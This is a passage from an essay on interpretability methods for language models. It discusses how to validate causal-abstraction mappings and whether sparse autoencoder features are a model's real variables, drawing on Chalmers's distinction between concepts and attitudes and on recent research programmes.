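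The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings. Geiger and colleagues define implementation this way, so a network implements a computation only relative to a class of permitted mappings. Linear mappings are the usual choice, and in 2025 they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear one. Small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables, with a vector's direction encoding the symbol and its order of magnitude encoding the position. A linear test would miss a variable like this, but a more flexible test might detect one that isn't there. Linear mappings don't completely remove that risk either, since linear swaps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

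Testing the mapping on unfamiliar material also helps. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. A mapping fitted to 40 of the memorised weekday questions would have no basis for labelling the other nine. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping that worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, so an ordinary held-out test set is too lenient. For language, a stricter test could fit the mapping on stories in French and English, then try it on recipes or questions about dates.

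Sparse autoencoders have an advantage that the benchmark scores don't reflect. They are trained without a causal model or examples of successful swaps, so training can't fit a feature to a proposed variable. If one feature, chosen in advance, passed the French and English test, that would be better evidence than the same score from a subspace trained to pass it. The advantage shrinks when researchers use swaps to choose among thousands of features.

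### A French text, the idea of French, and an instruction to write it

Even a successful swap does not show what role the variable has. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the concepts a system uses from its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and suppositions. In his example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the content is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A complete proposition could still be a goal, a belief or just a supposition.

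A feature labelled "French" could respond to several different things:

- **The input.** The text contains French words. A feature could detect these without the model using any idea of French as a language.
- **A concept.** The model is using the idea of French, for instance while explaining French grammar in English.
- **A judgement.** The model treats it as true that the user is writing in French.
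- **A goal.** The model is set to answer in French.

Top activating examples usually can't show which property of French text a feature represents, because nearly all of these properties occur together in ordinary French text. Time features are ambiguous in the same way. A feature for 2030 might be active because the prompt mentions that year, because the model treats 2030 as the present, or because the user has asked it to imagine a story set then.

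Chalmers doesn't require a system to have a mind for any of this. His example is a thermostat that represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Both are temperatures, but raising the reading turns the heating off, while raising the target turns it on. A swap can therefore distinguish the two even when they have the same label. The last row of the French and English table works in the same way.

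He also separates active attitudes from those that a system has even when they are inactive. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the inactive ones in the weights. A sparse autoencoder takes only activations as input, so if OLMo2 stores its current year in its weights, no dictionary would contain a feature for it.

### Real units or useful descriptions

One reason to treat features as approximations to the model's real units is that an autoencoder trained without labels finds directions for languages and years, and editing some of them has the expected effect. It would be odd if this had nothing to do with how the model is organised. The known faults, such as a French feature that is inactive on a common French word, have known causes in the training method, so a better method might correct them. The 95% scores in GPT-2 also show that linear subspaces for country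 and continent exist, and Chaudhary and Geiger point out that a dictionary whose features spanned those subspaces would score equally well.

On this view, current dictionaries imperfectly capture something real. If so, dictionaries should become more alike and score higher on swaps as they improve. But larger dictionaries have tended to be less consistent across random seeds. The view also needs to be falsifiable, because otherwise one could blame every bad result on the dictionary.

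A more modest view is that features are useful descriptions, whether or not the model computes with them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) don't dispute that features could be the model's own variables, but their case for using features doesn't depend on it. They observe that sparse autoencoders do badly when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. For example, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on dictionary features did no better than those trained directly on activations. That makes sense, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from.

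The simpler methods can't identify concepts that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues give examples of tasks that require this, such as finding what makes people click on a headline or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. In the research on time, the Gemma feature that best kept a forecast in the past was labeled "by and before", and it's hard to imagine anyone proposing that in advance. Someone who just wants French output can use a difference vector instead.

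A feature's usefulness also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare steering, which strengthens a model's language signal, with a search system that removes language features because they interfere with matching texts by meaning. But usefulness isn't enough to show that a feature is one of the model's own variables. A feature found while a model does addition, for example, is only a candidate and still has to pass a swap test.

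Two of the groups that did most to develop sparse autoencoders have moved in a practical direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its focus on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of directly solving safety problems. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is the need to investigate unwanted behaviour, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In Chalmers's terms, that is a question about attitudes, and a list of active concepts wouldn't answer it. Both teams were deciding where research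 is most likely to be useful, so their decisions don't show that models lack real units.

The remaining possibility is that researchers have to settle the question separately for each property. Sutter and colleagues similarly think researchers should choose mappings case by case, using linear ones where there is reason to expect linear storage. The benchmark results fit this view best. In the same Llama model, swaps of a learned subspace work well for the continent of a city, less well for its country, and badly for a carried digit. Training does not guarantee that a language model stores all three in the same way, or that all three are variables at all.

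Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about a feature's role. They count features that are active together as weak evidence, and an edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes by which the model could produce the same output. This is a lot of work for one property in one model, and the result may not carry over to other properties or models. For example, OLMo2 has a direction that sets the tense after a year is mentioned, but this doesn't give us reason to expect a single direction for the language of an answer.
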